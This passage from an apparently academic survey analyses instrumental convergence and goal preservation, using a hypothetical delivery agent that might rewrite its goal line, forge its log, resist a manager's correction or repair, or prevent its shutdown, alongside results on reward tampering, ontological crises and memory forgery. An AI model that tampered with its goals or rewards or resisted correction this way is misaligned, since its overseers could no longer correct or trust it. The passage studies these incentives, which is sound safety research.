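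The wide-scope reading therefore helps an agent that drops its goal instantly more than one that arranges to lose it later. An agent that edits its own storage is the second kind, even if the delay is brief, because the old goal still applies while the agent chooses the new one.

A theorem about shutdown has the same structure as Marian's case. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out Elliott Thornley's proof about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. One of Thornley's six assumptions is *backward induction*, in which the agent predicts its later choices and uses them to work out what each present action will lead to. The agent will then reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen otherwise. If Marian reasons in this way, she will foresee an unfinished wall and press her own button. Thorstad notes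 that some authors reject backward induction as a principle for choices over time. Southan, Ward and Semler must at least deny that means-rationality requires Marian to apply it with her present preferences.

### Irrational over a week but never on any day

According to the timing argument, an agent that is not irrational at any time is not irrational. Andreou (2023) discusses a challenge to this kind of inference from the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, who holds that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Suppose the delivery agent has a week to deliver a parcel and puts off the trip by an hour at a time. Each delay leaves the trip possible until the last, when the van breaks down. The agent plainly handled the week badly, even though it may be hard to find an hour in which it went wrong.

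If Tenenbaum is right, checking Marian's two days one moment at a time can't show that she was rational over both. But the delivery agent has the same goal throughout the week, to deliver the parcel, whereas Marian has her goal for only part of the two days. Southan, Ward and Semler could therefore reply that we have no goal by which to judge the two days as a whole. Tenenbaum's claim rules out one defence of the argument, but it doesn't refute the argument.

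### The goal-first objection

Another objection, which Southan, Ward and Semler call the goal-first objection, gives the goal priority over the agent that has it. Ronya's goal was to eat cake when someone offered it, and on Tuesday she didn't. According to this objection, it shouldn't matter whether she still had the goal.

Southan answers that Ronya fails only by the standard of a goal she no longer has. Means-rationality concerns how an agent pursues its own ends, and a former end has no more authority over the agent than a stranger's. We would need some further reason to give it authority. An agent might believe that a certain outcome is wrong, and so have a reason not to become an agent that would bring it about. Or giving up a goal might make the agent's life go worse. But neither reason can support the instrumental convergence thesis, which is meant to hold whether or not there are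 moral facts, and even for agents that have no well-being.

Whether giving up a goal is irrational depends on what we think a goal is. Southan describes it as an end that an agent intends to bring about. Some critics reply that a goal must work like a desire, steering the agent's decisions towards a particular outcome. If so, the goal would steer the agent away from deciding to abandon it. Philosophers have suggested something similar about people, namely that having an intention or desire partly consists in tending to take suitable means to fulfil it.

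This reply rests on a substantial assumption about how long a goal governs an agent's choices. A goal can guide everything the agent does with parcels today without guiding its decision about whether to keep the goal tomorrow. Southan, Ward and Semler's argument requires only that such a goal is possible. Their critics can accept this and still doubt that a capable agent would often have one.

The dispute also depends on what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of this. On a probabilistic account, roughly, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely. By that standard, leaving the goal line alone promotes collecting signatures, since edit A would reduce the number collected. But it doesn't make the agent more likely to achieve whatever goal it has at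 the time, because "full marks always" can't fail. The goal-first objection concerns the first kind of promotion, and Southan's answer treats only the agent's current goals as relevant. Sharadin argues that neither the probabilistic account nor a rival account based on fit can support the dangerous forms of instrumental convergence.

### Which goal scores the later hours?

Several critics think that the argument works only for an unusual kind of agent. Let Vₜ(sₜ) be the score that the goal held at time t gives to the state of the world at that time. (V is a single score here, and no longer a total over the whole future.) An agent could try to maximise either of two sums:

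- **Present goal throughout:** V₀(s₀) + V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + … , or Σ V₀(sₜ)
- **Goal of the moment:** V₀(s₀) + V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + … , or Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

The critics say that an ordinary goal-directed agent protects its goal because it maximises the first sum. An agent that maximises the second, they say, would rather swap its goal for an easier one, as the hedonistic agent did.

Southan denies that the argument is about hedonistic agents. Abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything, and the claim is only that doing so doesn't leave the agent with an unsatisfied goal. Southan suggests that an agent could judge the future by its present goal but treat failures of that goal as irrelevant once the agent no longer has it. This is a third rule, which can be tested on the delivery agent.

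As before, the agent scores 0.6 an hour on the usual round and 0.1 an hour once edit A has taken effect, and γ is 0.9. The third rule has two versions, depending on whether the agent counts successes or failures. A failure is the amount by which an hour's score falls short of full marks, which is 0.4 on the usual round.

| How the agent scores its future | Keep the goal line | Make edit A |
|---|---|---|
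| Present goal throughout | 6 | 1.5 |
| Goal of the moment | 6 | 9.6 |
| Present goal, counting successes only while it is held | 6 | 0.6 |
| Present goal, counting failures only while it is held | −4 | −0.4 |

(Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent valued edit A at 10 because it applied the new line to the present hour as well.)

Counting successes makes the agent keep its goal even more firmly than the ordinary rule does. Counting failures makes it drop the goal, because it expects to fail every hour that it still cares. Neither way of counting makes the two options equally good. Ronya's case looks neutral because she would have eaten every cake if she had kept her goal, so she counts no failures either way. Unlike the ignorant agent, which is also indifferent, she foresees that she will refuse the cake.

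Southan, Ward and Semler can accept the critics' contrast as a description of two designs, but they have to deny that means-rationality requires an agent to have the first. If an agent really does maximise one of these sums, the sum determines whether it should make the edit, and the agent has no free choice unless the options tie. The permission they defend applies to agents that intend to bring about an end without ranking all possible futures by a fixed formula. Omohundro's utility maximiser does rank futures this way, so the permission does not apply to it.

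Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory and reaches a result more favourable to Bostrom. Gallow finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent's choices towards preserving its basic desires, even if those desires are chosen at random. But decision theory ordinarily ranks an agent's options by the desires it has when it chooses, so Southan, Ward and Semler could accept the calculation and question whether means-rationality requires that standard. A bias is also weaker than a requirement, and Thorstad groups Gallow with Sharadin and with Southan, Ward and Semler as critics of the instrumental convergence argument.

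### Other reasons to expect goals to last

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that advanced AI systems will probably judge the future by their present goals, whether or not rationality requires it. Humans roughly do this, current AI systems seem to do it a bit, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. If a powerful system of this kind had even slightly wrong goals, it might seek power to preserve and pursue them.

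Southan found this plausible and said *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* has "a narrow target", namely the argument that instrumental rationality alone leads agents to preserve their goals. The commenter's case needs further assumptions about how people will build AI systems, so it may not hold for a superintelligence unlike anything we know. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that held for almost any intelligent agent.

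For designers, the concession brings the two sides quite close, since Everitt and colleagues also made goal protection depend on how an agent is built. The two sides still disagree about whether an agent that doesn't judge by its present goal is making a mistake.

### The Russian nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a human version of the conflict in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

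Unlike Marian, the nobleman has no button that would preserve his goal, so he signs a document that will bring about the outcome even if he loses the goal. If he had signed nothing, changed his mind at forty and kept the land, then by the timing argument he would never have failed at a goal he had at the time. Yet signing was an effective means to something he wanted, and his younger self could reasonably have objected if he had refused to sign only because he would no longer care at forty. Southan, Ward and Semler can say that signing was rationally permitted but not required, and that the older man makes no mistake about means if he tries to get the document revoked.

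The nobleman's remark about ceasing to exist complicates this defence. If he is right, *he* doesn't lack his ideals at any later time, because the man who lacks them is someone else. His case is then like that of the woman who wanted her children provided for after her death, and his young self has the same reason to plan for a future he won't see. Similarly, if final values distinguish one software agent from another, as Bostrom suggests they might, an agent that rewrote its goal line would be replaced by a different agent.

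Parfit also noticed that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I may want this only if I still feel like swimming then. Ronya's goal may well be of this kind, and if so, she loses nothing by her own standard when she gives it up. But the nobleman wants the peasants to have the land whatever he comes to think about it. The timing argument is much more convincing for conditional goals. The delivery agent's goal line specifies signatures each hour and contains no clause such as "for as long as this line is here", so, read plainly, it also covers the hours after edit A.

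### An agent about to rewrite its goal line

Suppose the delivery agent is considering edit A to its goal line and correctly predicts that the edit will leave it parked most of the time. Omohundro would normally call the edit a mistake, but Southan, Ward and Semler would not call it a mistake about means. An observer who accepts their view can't infer that the agent will keep the line just because it is intelligent and rational. The observer has to find out how the agent evaluates its future, perhaps by reading its code.

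The dispute also affects how we should describe an agent that lets the manager correct its goal. If giving up a goal is irrational, an agent with no other goal to serve must either resist her or reason badly, unless its goal rewards accepting the correction, as in Hudson's design. If giving up a goal is merely optional, the agent can let her change it without any defect in its reasoning, but she has no assurance that it will, since it could just as rationally drive away.

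Even on this view, some edits would be irrational. If the agent forges the signature for 12 Mill Lane, as in edit C, it still has the goal of collecting real signatures, and it keeps failing at it while the parcel sits in the van. The timing argument applies only to an agent that has lost its old goal. This loss is easy to establish for edit A but much harder for edit D, where the goal line keeps its wording but the code interprets "address" differently.

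## When a rewritten goal is still the same goal

Whether the delivery agent still has its old goal after edit D depends on what makes two goals the same. Omohundro and Bostrom need an answer to say what a rational agent protects, and Southan, Ward and Semler need one to say when an agent has given up a goal.

### Four tests

An edit might count as leaving the goal the same if it passes one of these tests:

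- **Same text:** the goal line is the same, letter for letter.
- **Same ranking:** the agent, running its code as it now stands, would put all possible outcomes in the same order if it knew what had really happened in each.
- **Same behaviour:** the agent does what it would have done without the edit.
- **Approval:** the old utility function, applied with correct foresight, values the edited agent's future at least as highly as the unedited agent's.

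If the agent parks whenever its plans tie, the four edits come out as follows:

| Is it still the same goal? | Edit A ("full marks always") | Edit B (new notation) | Edit C (forged signature) | Edit D (new reading of "address") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | no | no | yes | yes |
| Same ranking | no | yes | yes | no |
| Same behaviour | no | yes | no | no |
| Approval | no | yes | no | no |

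Only edit A gets the same answer from every test. The result for C under "same behaviour" also depends on whether we count the log as part of the policy. If the log is only an input, the policy that maps logs to actions is unchanged. In Orseau and Ring's models, code and memory together make up the policy, so a forged entry produces a new policy.

Behaviour and approval match in the table because every edit that changed what the agent did that afternoon also lost it a signature. They can differ for other edits, since the agent would approve better route-finding code under its old function even though the code would change what it does. Approval can also differ from ranking. The agent would approve adding the clause about punishing thieves under its old function, but it would then give up 2.5 to punish a theft, which it would not have done before. Approval therefore shows that an edit is good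 by the old standard, but such an edit can still change the goal. Theorem 16, the guarantee for realistic agents, is about approval in this sense.

### Adding a constant to every score

A ranking has to cover gambles as well as certain outcomes, because most plans are gambles. Suppose someone edits the goal line so that the agent squares each hour's score. The agent still prefers a higher score to a lower one, but it may choose differently when a gamble is involved. Given a choice between a certain 0.75 and an even chance of 1 or 0.4, the agent would take the certain option under the original line, because the gamble averages only 0.70. Under the squared line it would take the gamble, which averages 0.58 against about 0.56 for the certain option. Squaring the score therefore changes the agent's preferences.

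Adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number is normally harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that neither change alters which behaviour is best. If the delivery agent subtracts 1 from every hourly score, each plan loses 10 in total. Delivering falls from 10 to 0 and parking falls from 7.5 to −2.5, so delivering is still better by 2.5.

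The subtraction is harmless only if every plan lasts equally long, and an agent that can die has plans that end early. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes this problem in AIXI. Some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses eventually stop producing observations, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. If it gives 0.5 to one observation and 0.4 to the only other, 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where death means that it never observes or acts again.

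They prove that every policy then has exactly the value it would have if the missing probability led to a permanent state with a reward of 0. The reward is 0 because steps that never happen add nothing to the total, so no designer has to choose it.

Suppose the delivery agent, whose usual round is worth 0.6 an hour and 6 in total, could also destroy itself at once by driving off a pier. Death is worth 0, so the agent stays on the road. After someone subtracts 1 from each reward, living is worth −0.4/(1 − 0.9) = −4. Death is still worth 0, so the agent drives off the pier. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment and has at least one option whose value isn't zero will avoid certain, immediate death if no reward is negative, and seek it if all rewards are negative.

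Subtracting the same amount from every reward can reverse an agent's choice, even if all the rewards stay positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment where a safe action earns 1 per step, while a risky one earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the agent collects. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for successive steps, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If we subtract 0.6 from both rewards, playing safe is worth 0.4 and taking the risk about 0.47.

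This is consistent with the ranking test, because the subtraction lowered every outcome except death and so changed the order. If the designer writes death into the model as a state with its own reward and subtracts 1 there too, death is worth −10, and the agent again prefers to live. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to include the outcomes in which the agent no longer exists.

The reversal also depends on treating the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability and death tend to coincide, and suggest that the gap may represent ignorance about what comes next. An agent can handle ignorance by considering every way of spreading the missing probability over possible futures and planning for the worst. With rewards from 0 to 1, the worst future brings 0 forever, which gives the same values as death. After the subtraction, it brings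 −1 forever, or −10 in total, so the delivery agent would choose to keep living, which is worth −4. Under this rule, adding a constant to every reward never reverses a choice, because it shifts the value of every future, including the worst, by the same amount. But as Wyeth and Hutter say, ignorance alone does not justify planning for the worst.

Martin and colleagues see a possible use for the effect. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, perhaps before it became dangerous. They add that such an agent would itself be a hazard.

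### Different goals behind the same behaviour

An observer can apply the behaviour test without reading the notebook, but the test can't distinguish between agents that act identically and want different things. One agent might drive to Mill Lane to get a signature. Another might make the same drive because it has the kind of utility function that Everitt and colleagues constructed, which gives it the maximum score just for following its policy.

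That construction assumes that both agents are good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption and divide an agent into a reward function, which specifies what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and biases. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it is given.

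Someone who watches the delivery agent's trips could therefore explain them in any of these ways:

- The agent wants signatures and plans well.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this routine regardless.
- It wants to perform each of these actions for its own sake, and its planner picks whatever brings the most reward at once.
- It hates performing each of these actions, and its planner picks whatever brings the least reward at once.
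- It wants to avoid signatures, and its planner does the opposite of what would serve that aim.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't eliminate the strange ones. The second, third and fourth explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest available. The last is about as simple as the first, because a very short program can reverse both the reward function and the planner. More observation doesn't help either, since the argument holds even when the observer knows the policy perfectly.

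An observer who must act on the agent's behalf without knowing its reward function could cause a large loss in practice. Whatever the observer does, under some reward function the resulting loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

The simplicity part of the argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled what that means. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people often agree about when someone has made a mistake. They conclude that people must share assumptions about how goals and errors show up in behaviour, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. The observer in *Agents and Devices* relied on such an assumption, because it used one fixed program to translate goals into behaviour.

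Reading the notebook helps, but we still have to decide what counts as part of the goal. Suppose a technician changes the goal line to count missing signatures and changes the code to choose the plan with the lowest total. Either change alone would make the agent choose the plan with the most missing signatures, but together they express the original goal in different notation, as when an engineer minimises a loss instead of maximising a gain.

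The ranking test therefore has to use the goal line and the code together, and edit D fails it. But someone could reply that looking up an address is part of planning, in which case edit D gives the agent a new way to go wrong but doesn't change its goal. Everything the agent does is consistent with both descriptions.

### Goals that refer to a place

Two agents each have a notebook in which line 1 reads "Deliver on time". One has the goal of following whatever instruction is on line 1. The other has the goal of delivering on time, which it stores on line 1. They behave alike until someone edits that line.

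A customer now changes line 1 to "Stay parked", and both agents park. The agent whose goal refers to line 1 itself still has its old goal and is fulfilling it, but the rewrite has replaced the other agent's goal.

The difference matters more when the agent can make the edit itself. Suppose line 1 holds the delivery agent's signature rule, and the agent is considering edit A. It scores 0.6 an hour on its usual round, and leaving the line alone is worth 6. If its goal is to score well by whatever rule line 1 holds at the time, the edit is worth 9.6, as it was for the agent that scored by its goal of the moment. If its goal is the signature rule itself, the edit is worth 1.5.

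Hudson offers a formal test for such an incentive to tamper. The test caps the value the agent gives to a future in which its stored goal has changed, so that it can't exceed the value of the same future with the goal preserved. If the cap changes which actions are best, the original goal gives the agent an incentive to tamper. With the place-referring goal, the cap reduces the value of rewriting from 9.6 to 6, so rewriting no longer beats leaving the line alone. With the content-stating goal, rewriting was worth only 1.5, and the cap makes no difference.

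The place-referring goal survives the rewrite under the ranking test. Both before and after the edit, the agent gives its top ranking to a future in which line 1 reads "full marks always" and the van stays parked. The rewrite also scores well under the old utility function. An agent can therefore keep exactly the same goal and stop doing everything its designers wanted.

Such an agent follows any instruction that appears in line 1, but it accepts corrections only when they make its task easier. If the manager wanted to install a stricter rule, under which the agent would score 0.4 an hour from the next hour on, her correction would be worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 4, or 4.2, so the agent would do better by keeping her away from the notebook.

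A goal can also refer to a place at a particular time, such as "do what was written in line 1 on the first day". Writing in line 1 today can't change that goal, because the first day is over. The agent may still end up parked, since the current line is its only evidence of what was written there originally. For this agent, edit A resembles edit C because it falsifies a record and leaves the goal intact.

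The kind of goal the delivery agent has depends on how its code values future hours, which the wording of its goal line doesn't show. If the code evaluates those hours using the words in the line now, the agent's goal is what those words describe, even if the line is later rewritten. If it uses the words the agent expects to be there later, the goal is whatever the line contains at the time, and the agent is hedonistic in the sense of Everitt and colleagues.

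### Goals that change by a rule

Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that learns what to value. It has a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that gives each one a probability in the light of the agent's history, so the weights shift as the history grows. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the agent's utility function nevertheless stays the same throughout. Dewey's agent scores a history h by

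u′(h) = Σ P(u | h) · u(h)

where the sum runs over every u in the pool and P(u | h) is the probability of u given h. The result depends only on h, so u′ is itself an ordinary utility function that never changes.

The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates Dewey's agent with a drone that has to bring you a sandwich. The drone starts by giving equal weight to two utility functions, one that rewards delivery to your home and one that rewards delivery to your workplace. It can find out where you are, but looking lowers its utility slightly, say by 0.1. If it delivers without looking, its expected utility under u′ is 0.5. If it looks first and then flies to the right place, the weight of the correct function rises to 1, and its utility under u′ is 0.9. A drone that judged future outcomes by its current equal weights would expect 0.5 from delivering to either place and 0.4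 if it looked first, so it would never look.

When the drone's working goal changes from "home or work" to "work", its behaviour changes too, but its ranking of whole histories, which include what it saw along the way, stays the same. Similarly, a delivery agent that revises its goal line in response to complaints fails the text test every evening, but it may be following one goal all along. It has reason to keep the instruction to revise only if it scores the future by the whole rule. If it uses each evening's revised goal line instead, it has the reason Everitt and colleagues gave for deleting the instruction.

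However, Hibbard's point can apply too broadly, because any change that depends on history in a fixed way can be described as a single fixed rule. Even the hedonistic agent follows such a rule if the history includes its edits, since it always scores each moment by whatever function it has installed by then. If following a fixed rule were enough to keep a goal the same, that agent would never change its goal, no matter how often it rewrote that function.

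An agent with a fixed rule can also steer the rule's outcome. *value learners and wireheading* suggests checking whether an agent that takes its values from people would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains. Armstrong calls this kind of problem *motivated value selection* and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

The utility function in Hibbard's design follows human values as they develop, so the rule includes a safeguard against an agent that makes people easier to please. In the strictest version, the agent compares people's valuation of an action's results at each later time with their valuation just before it acted. If any later valuation is higher, the agent's utility is 0. The agent gains nothing by persuading people to like what it has done, but the rule also penalises it when people come to appreciate a result for good reasons.

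Hibbard wants to hold constant the "design intention", which includes how the utility function is supposed to evolve. The proof that an ideal agent never edits itself also implies that it would preserve such a rule. Hibbard accepts that the proof doesn't apply to an agent with limited resources whose surroundings can alter it.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

The ranking test compares two orderings of the same outcomes, but an agent that learns may come to divide the world into different outcomes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent first understands temperature as the movement of atoms, then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. No one has edited its goal, but the agent can't apply that goal until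 it restates it in terms of the new model. An *ontological crisis* is this need to restate a goal after a change in the agent's *ontology*, its model of what the world contains.

De Blanc works through a small example in which an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

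To restate the goal, de Blanc looks for a translation from each model to the other. The translations should let either model stand in for the other as accurately as possible, both in predicting where a move leads and in predicting what the agent will see. A computer search, in the best of ten runs, matched the new positions to the old ones like this:

| New position | Old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
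| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right-hand end is therefore still worth 1 and every other position 0. But if the goal had been to stand in position 2, the same table would make the new position 2 worth 1 and the middle of the corridor worth about a half. The rewritten goal would then have a halfway state, although the agent could only meet or miss the original.

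The ranking test can't directly show whether that is still the same goal, because the old ranking didn't include a fifth position. Scoring the new goal with the old utility function can't show this either, because that function assigns no value to the new positions until somebody has translated it. The agent's behaviour may change simply because it knows more about the corridor. We can only judge whether the translation is good.

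De Blanc's method is ad hoc, works only for models with a limited number of states, and becomes impractical for large ones. De Blanc notes that an agent could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to its own observations, since the set of possible observations stays the same. But designers usually care about the world outside, and an agent might manipulate its observations. Programmers could also define the goal in one model they understand and have it translated automatically into all the others before they switch the agent on. The later restatements would then follow a fixed rule, and the agent would have a single utility function in Hibbard's sense.

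Hibbard describes a looser arrangement in which the designer gives the agent a description, such as a person's name, address and photograph, and the agent looks for something in its learned model that fits. As the model improves, the description may come to fit something else. If nothing fits, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears.

Edit D also changes what a description refers to, because "address" used to mean the recipient's address and now means the sender's. De Blanc's standard gives a reason to treat this edit differently from an improved model. A good translation preserves predictions about what the agent will find, and driving to the sender's address leads to a different door from driving to the recipient's. The agent has learned nothing that would make the sender's address a better version of the recipient's.

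### What would settle the choice of test

There may be no single correct test for whether a rewritten goal is still the same goal. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) argues that once a system can modify the machinery it uses to preserve its identity, whether it remains the same system depends on which structure we choose to treat as unifying it. If so, we have to choose a test that suits our purpose.

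A depot that wants to detect tampering should compare the old and new text of the code and the log as well as the goal line. Someone who needs to know where the van will go tonight should predict its behaviour. Approval under the agent's old function is the right test for predicting which edits a realistic agent will make to itself. Anyone who thinks an outside standard defines the goal would naturally use the same test, but with the manager's function instead.

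The ranking test is the best of the four for telling whether the agent's preferences have changed. It ignores changes in notation, and it distinguishes a false belief from a new aim. To apply it, we need a full list of outcomes, including the agent's death, and, if the agent's model of the world has changed, a translation between the old model and the new one. We also need to decide which parts of the code express the goal and which only serve it, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't decide this from the agent's behaviour.

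Whether the agent would resist a repair is useful evidence of whether an edit changed its preferences. After edit D, it expects 2.5 from returning the parcel to its sender. If a technician restored the old reading, the agent would drive to 12 Mill Lane instead, which is worth 0 by its present reading, so it has a reason to resist. This supports counting edit D as a preference change. If the agent were instead programmed to treat its reading of "address" as a guess at what the manager meant and to check it against her instructions, it could recognise the new reading as a mistake and welcome the repair.

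After edit C, the agent has no such reason to resist. It believes that all four parcels have signatures, so it expects that correcting the log would at worst cause an unnecessary trip. But a lack of resistance doesn't prove that the goal is intact. After edit A, every outcome gets full marks, including one in which the manager restores the original line, so the agent has no reason to stop her even though its old goal is gone.

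## Whether the agent can trust what its memory says

Edit C, the forged signature for 12 Mill Lane, changes what the delivery agent believes, and therefore its effective objective, but not its preferences. This is reassuring only if the agent can find out that the belief is false, so how much the difference between belief and preference matters in practice depends on whether the agent can check its own log.

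### When a change in the records acts like a change of goal

Some edits to an agent's records do change its preferences. In work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider a reward function that scores the agent's beliefs rather than its raw observations. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that the world is in the first of two states, one predictive model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function gives more reward for a high first number, switching models makes the function favour the opposite behaviour, although neither the function nor the world has changed.

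Suppose the delivery agent's log marks a signed parcel with a tick and an unsigned one with a cross, and the goal line counts ticks. A technician then swaps the two marks in the code that writes the log. Every new entry is accurate by the new convention, so the agent believes nothing false, but it now gets the most ticks by avoiding signatures. This edit reverses the agent's ranking of outcomes, so it is more like edit D, the new reading of "address", than edit C.

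An agent that foresees such a reversal may want to protect the code that forms its beliefs as well as the line that states its goal. Everitt and colleagues note that it could also allow an update to its predictive model if the reward function were updated to match. An agent that plans as if its current model will keep choosing its actions has no reason to do either.

### True and counterfeit histories

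Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* considers an agent whose memory the environment can forge. In each cycle the environment supplies the agent's entire memory but leaves its code unchanged. The agent does not allow for the possibility of forgery, so it plans as if the memory were its actual history.

A stored history is *true* if it meets two conditions:

- It contains exactly one pair of action and observation for each cycle so far.
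- Every earlier memory is the beginning of the next one, so the record has only ever grown, by one pair at a time.

Any other stored history is *counterfeit*. Changing "12 Mill Lane" to "21 Mill Lane" in an old line makes the log counterfeit, and so does inserting a false signature among the morning's entries. But if a passer-by signs in the recipient's name and the agent records this as the latest observation, the history is still true by this definition, even if misleading, because the definition concerns tampering with the record and not the honesty of what goes into it.

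By Theorem 1, an agent can prove that some histories are counterfeit. The agent knows its own policy, so it can work out what it would have done at each point in the record. If a recorded action differs from that, someone has tampered with the record. Suppose the log also lists the agent's trips, and it shows a signature from 12 Mill Lane at noon, then a trip at one o'clock to deliver the same parcel. The agent would never have made that trip with the signature already in the log, so one of the two entries must be false, though the check doesn't reveal which.

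A history passes the check if the policy would have chosen every recorded action. Edit C passes if the forger dates the signature after the agent's last trip, because the agent has not yet acted on the signature.

One might hope that an agent with sufficiently complex behaviour would be safe once its history was long enough. Theorem 2 rules this out by describing an environment that fools any agent of this kind:

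1. It lets the history grow normally for some number of cycles, say ten.
2. It deletes the last five entries and changes the final observation among those that remain.
3. It repeats this for ever.

After 100 cycles the agent's record has 50 entries and the agent has undergone ten changes, none of which it can detect. The record is consistent because each remaining action was the agent's response to the observations before it. The number of undetected changes grows in proportion to time. Orseau and Ring add that the environment may learn more about the agent than the agent realises, since it has seen the agent's behaviour during periods the agent no longer remembers.

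### Forgeries that survive a check against the clock

An agent with a trustworthy clock could detect that trick, because 100 hours should have produced 100 entries. Orseau and Ring call a history *watch-consistent* if it has as many entries as there have been cycles. They ask which agents an environment can still fool when every forged history must be watch-consistent and fit the agent's policy. They label their three answers "statements" and support them with "arguments" because full proofs would need more formal machinery, so the answers are less secure than the theorems.

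The first statement is that an environment can change the memory of a prediction-seeking agent infinitely often. In a world that follows a computable rule, an ideal predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes, and after that the environment can compute what the agent will do. For example, every observation might be 0 in one world and 1 in another. Once the agent would have stopped making mistakes in both, the environment can write a complete, correct-looking history for either and switch between them in every cycle. The agent never notices a contradiction because it never has both histories at once.

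According to the second statement, the same holds for a reward-seeking agent. In some environments, such an agent eventually stops exploring and settles into computable behaviour, and the forger can proceed as before. A designer could make the agent explore forever, but the agent must behave computably most of the time to collect reward. If the forger can predict when those times are, the argument still works. Encrypting the history would help only in environments that give the agent a way to write to its own memory, and many don't.

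A knowledge-seeking agent does better. The third statement is that an environment can change this agent's memory only a finite number of times without leaving an inconsistency. If a forger could always predict the agent's actions, there could be two worlds that differ only in what would happen if the agent did something unpredicted. The agent would never do it, so it would never learn which world it was in. But Orseau had already proved that this kind of agent eventually learns such things, so its actions can't be consistently predictable, and the forger doesn't know which actions to write down.

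Orseau and Ring point out a gap in this argument. A forger might not need to predict anything if it could turn the real history into a false but consistent one by some mechanical rule, such as swapping symbols. Swapping all 0s and 1s fails because the agent's first action is fixed, but Orseau and Ring do not show that every other rule fails.

Even if the third statement is correct, it gives little assurance about the delivery agent. The number of forgeries may be finite but large, and one is enough to leave a parcel in the van. Also, the knowledge-seeking agent is hard to fool because nobody can predict it, but a depot wants a predictable delivery agent.

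### A secure corner of memory

Hibbard accepts that the situation seems hopeless for an agent whose whole memory is exposed, but considers a mixed case more realistic. The agent has a small secure memory, which the environment can neither read nor write, and a much larger vulnerable one. It keeps the key for *message authentication codes* in the secure memory. Each code is a short tag that the agent computes from a text and the key. A forger who changes the text can't produce the matching tag without the key.

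The delivery agent could tag each page of its log and check the tags every hour. Edit C would then fail the check, unless the customer had also obtained the key. The forger in Theorem 2 could still delete recent pages undetected, because the older pages would carry valid tags. To detect this, the agent would also need to keep a running count of its entries in the secure part. From a failed check, the agent could learn that a page is false but not what was originally written there.

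Hibbard observes that protecting the secure memory would become an instrumental action, one the agent takes to serve its other goals. The proposal reduces the problem to protecting a few bits but doesn't remove it, since an embedded agent's secure memory is still a physical object. The key also can't prevent forgery by the agent itself.

### Why random behaviour can be better

The agent may also be able to limit the damage from changes to its memory that it can't detect. Theorem 3 describes an environment in which an agent that acts at random does better than every deterministic agent, meaning one that always does the same thing in the same memory state.

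In each of the first two cycles, the environment gives the agent a reward of 0 and sets its memory to the same blank state. It records the agent's second action, which is the first the agent takes in that state. From then on, if the agent repeats that action, the environment gives it 0 and blanks its memory again. If the agent does anything else, it gets 1.

In the third cycle, a deterministic agent is in the same state it was in before its second action, so it does the same thing. It gets a reward of 0, returns to the blank state and repeats the action forever. Its average reward is 0, however intelligent it is. An agent that picks each action at random sometimes takes a different action and gets a reward of 1.

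Orseau and Ring give the random agent's average as 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of available actions, and Hibbard repeats this figure. But under their stated rule, the agent gets 1 whenever it avoids one particular action, which happens with probability 1 − 1/|A|. Both figures are 1/2 when there are two actions. With ten actions, the random agent averages 0.9 instead of 0.1, so the correction increases the advantage of acting randomly.

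The trap works only if the agent loses track of time. A deterministic agent with a secure clock could do one thing in even hours and another in odd hours, and so collect the reward in many cycles. A more capable environment could defeat that agent too if it worked out the schedule.

Hibbard compares the theorem to matching pennies, a game in which two players each lay down a coin and one of them wins if the coins match. A player who can predict the other always wins, but one who picks heads or tails with equal chance wins half the time against anybody. Hibbard simulated players that learned each other's habits from lookup tables, which grew when a player won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player ended up with all the resources and the other never recovered.

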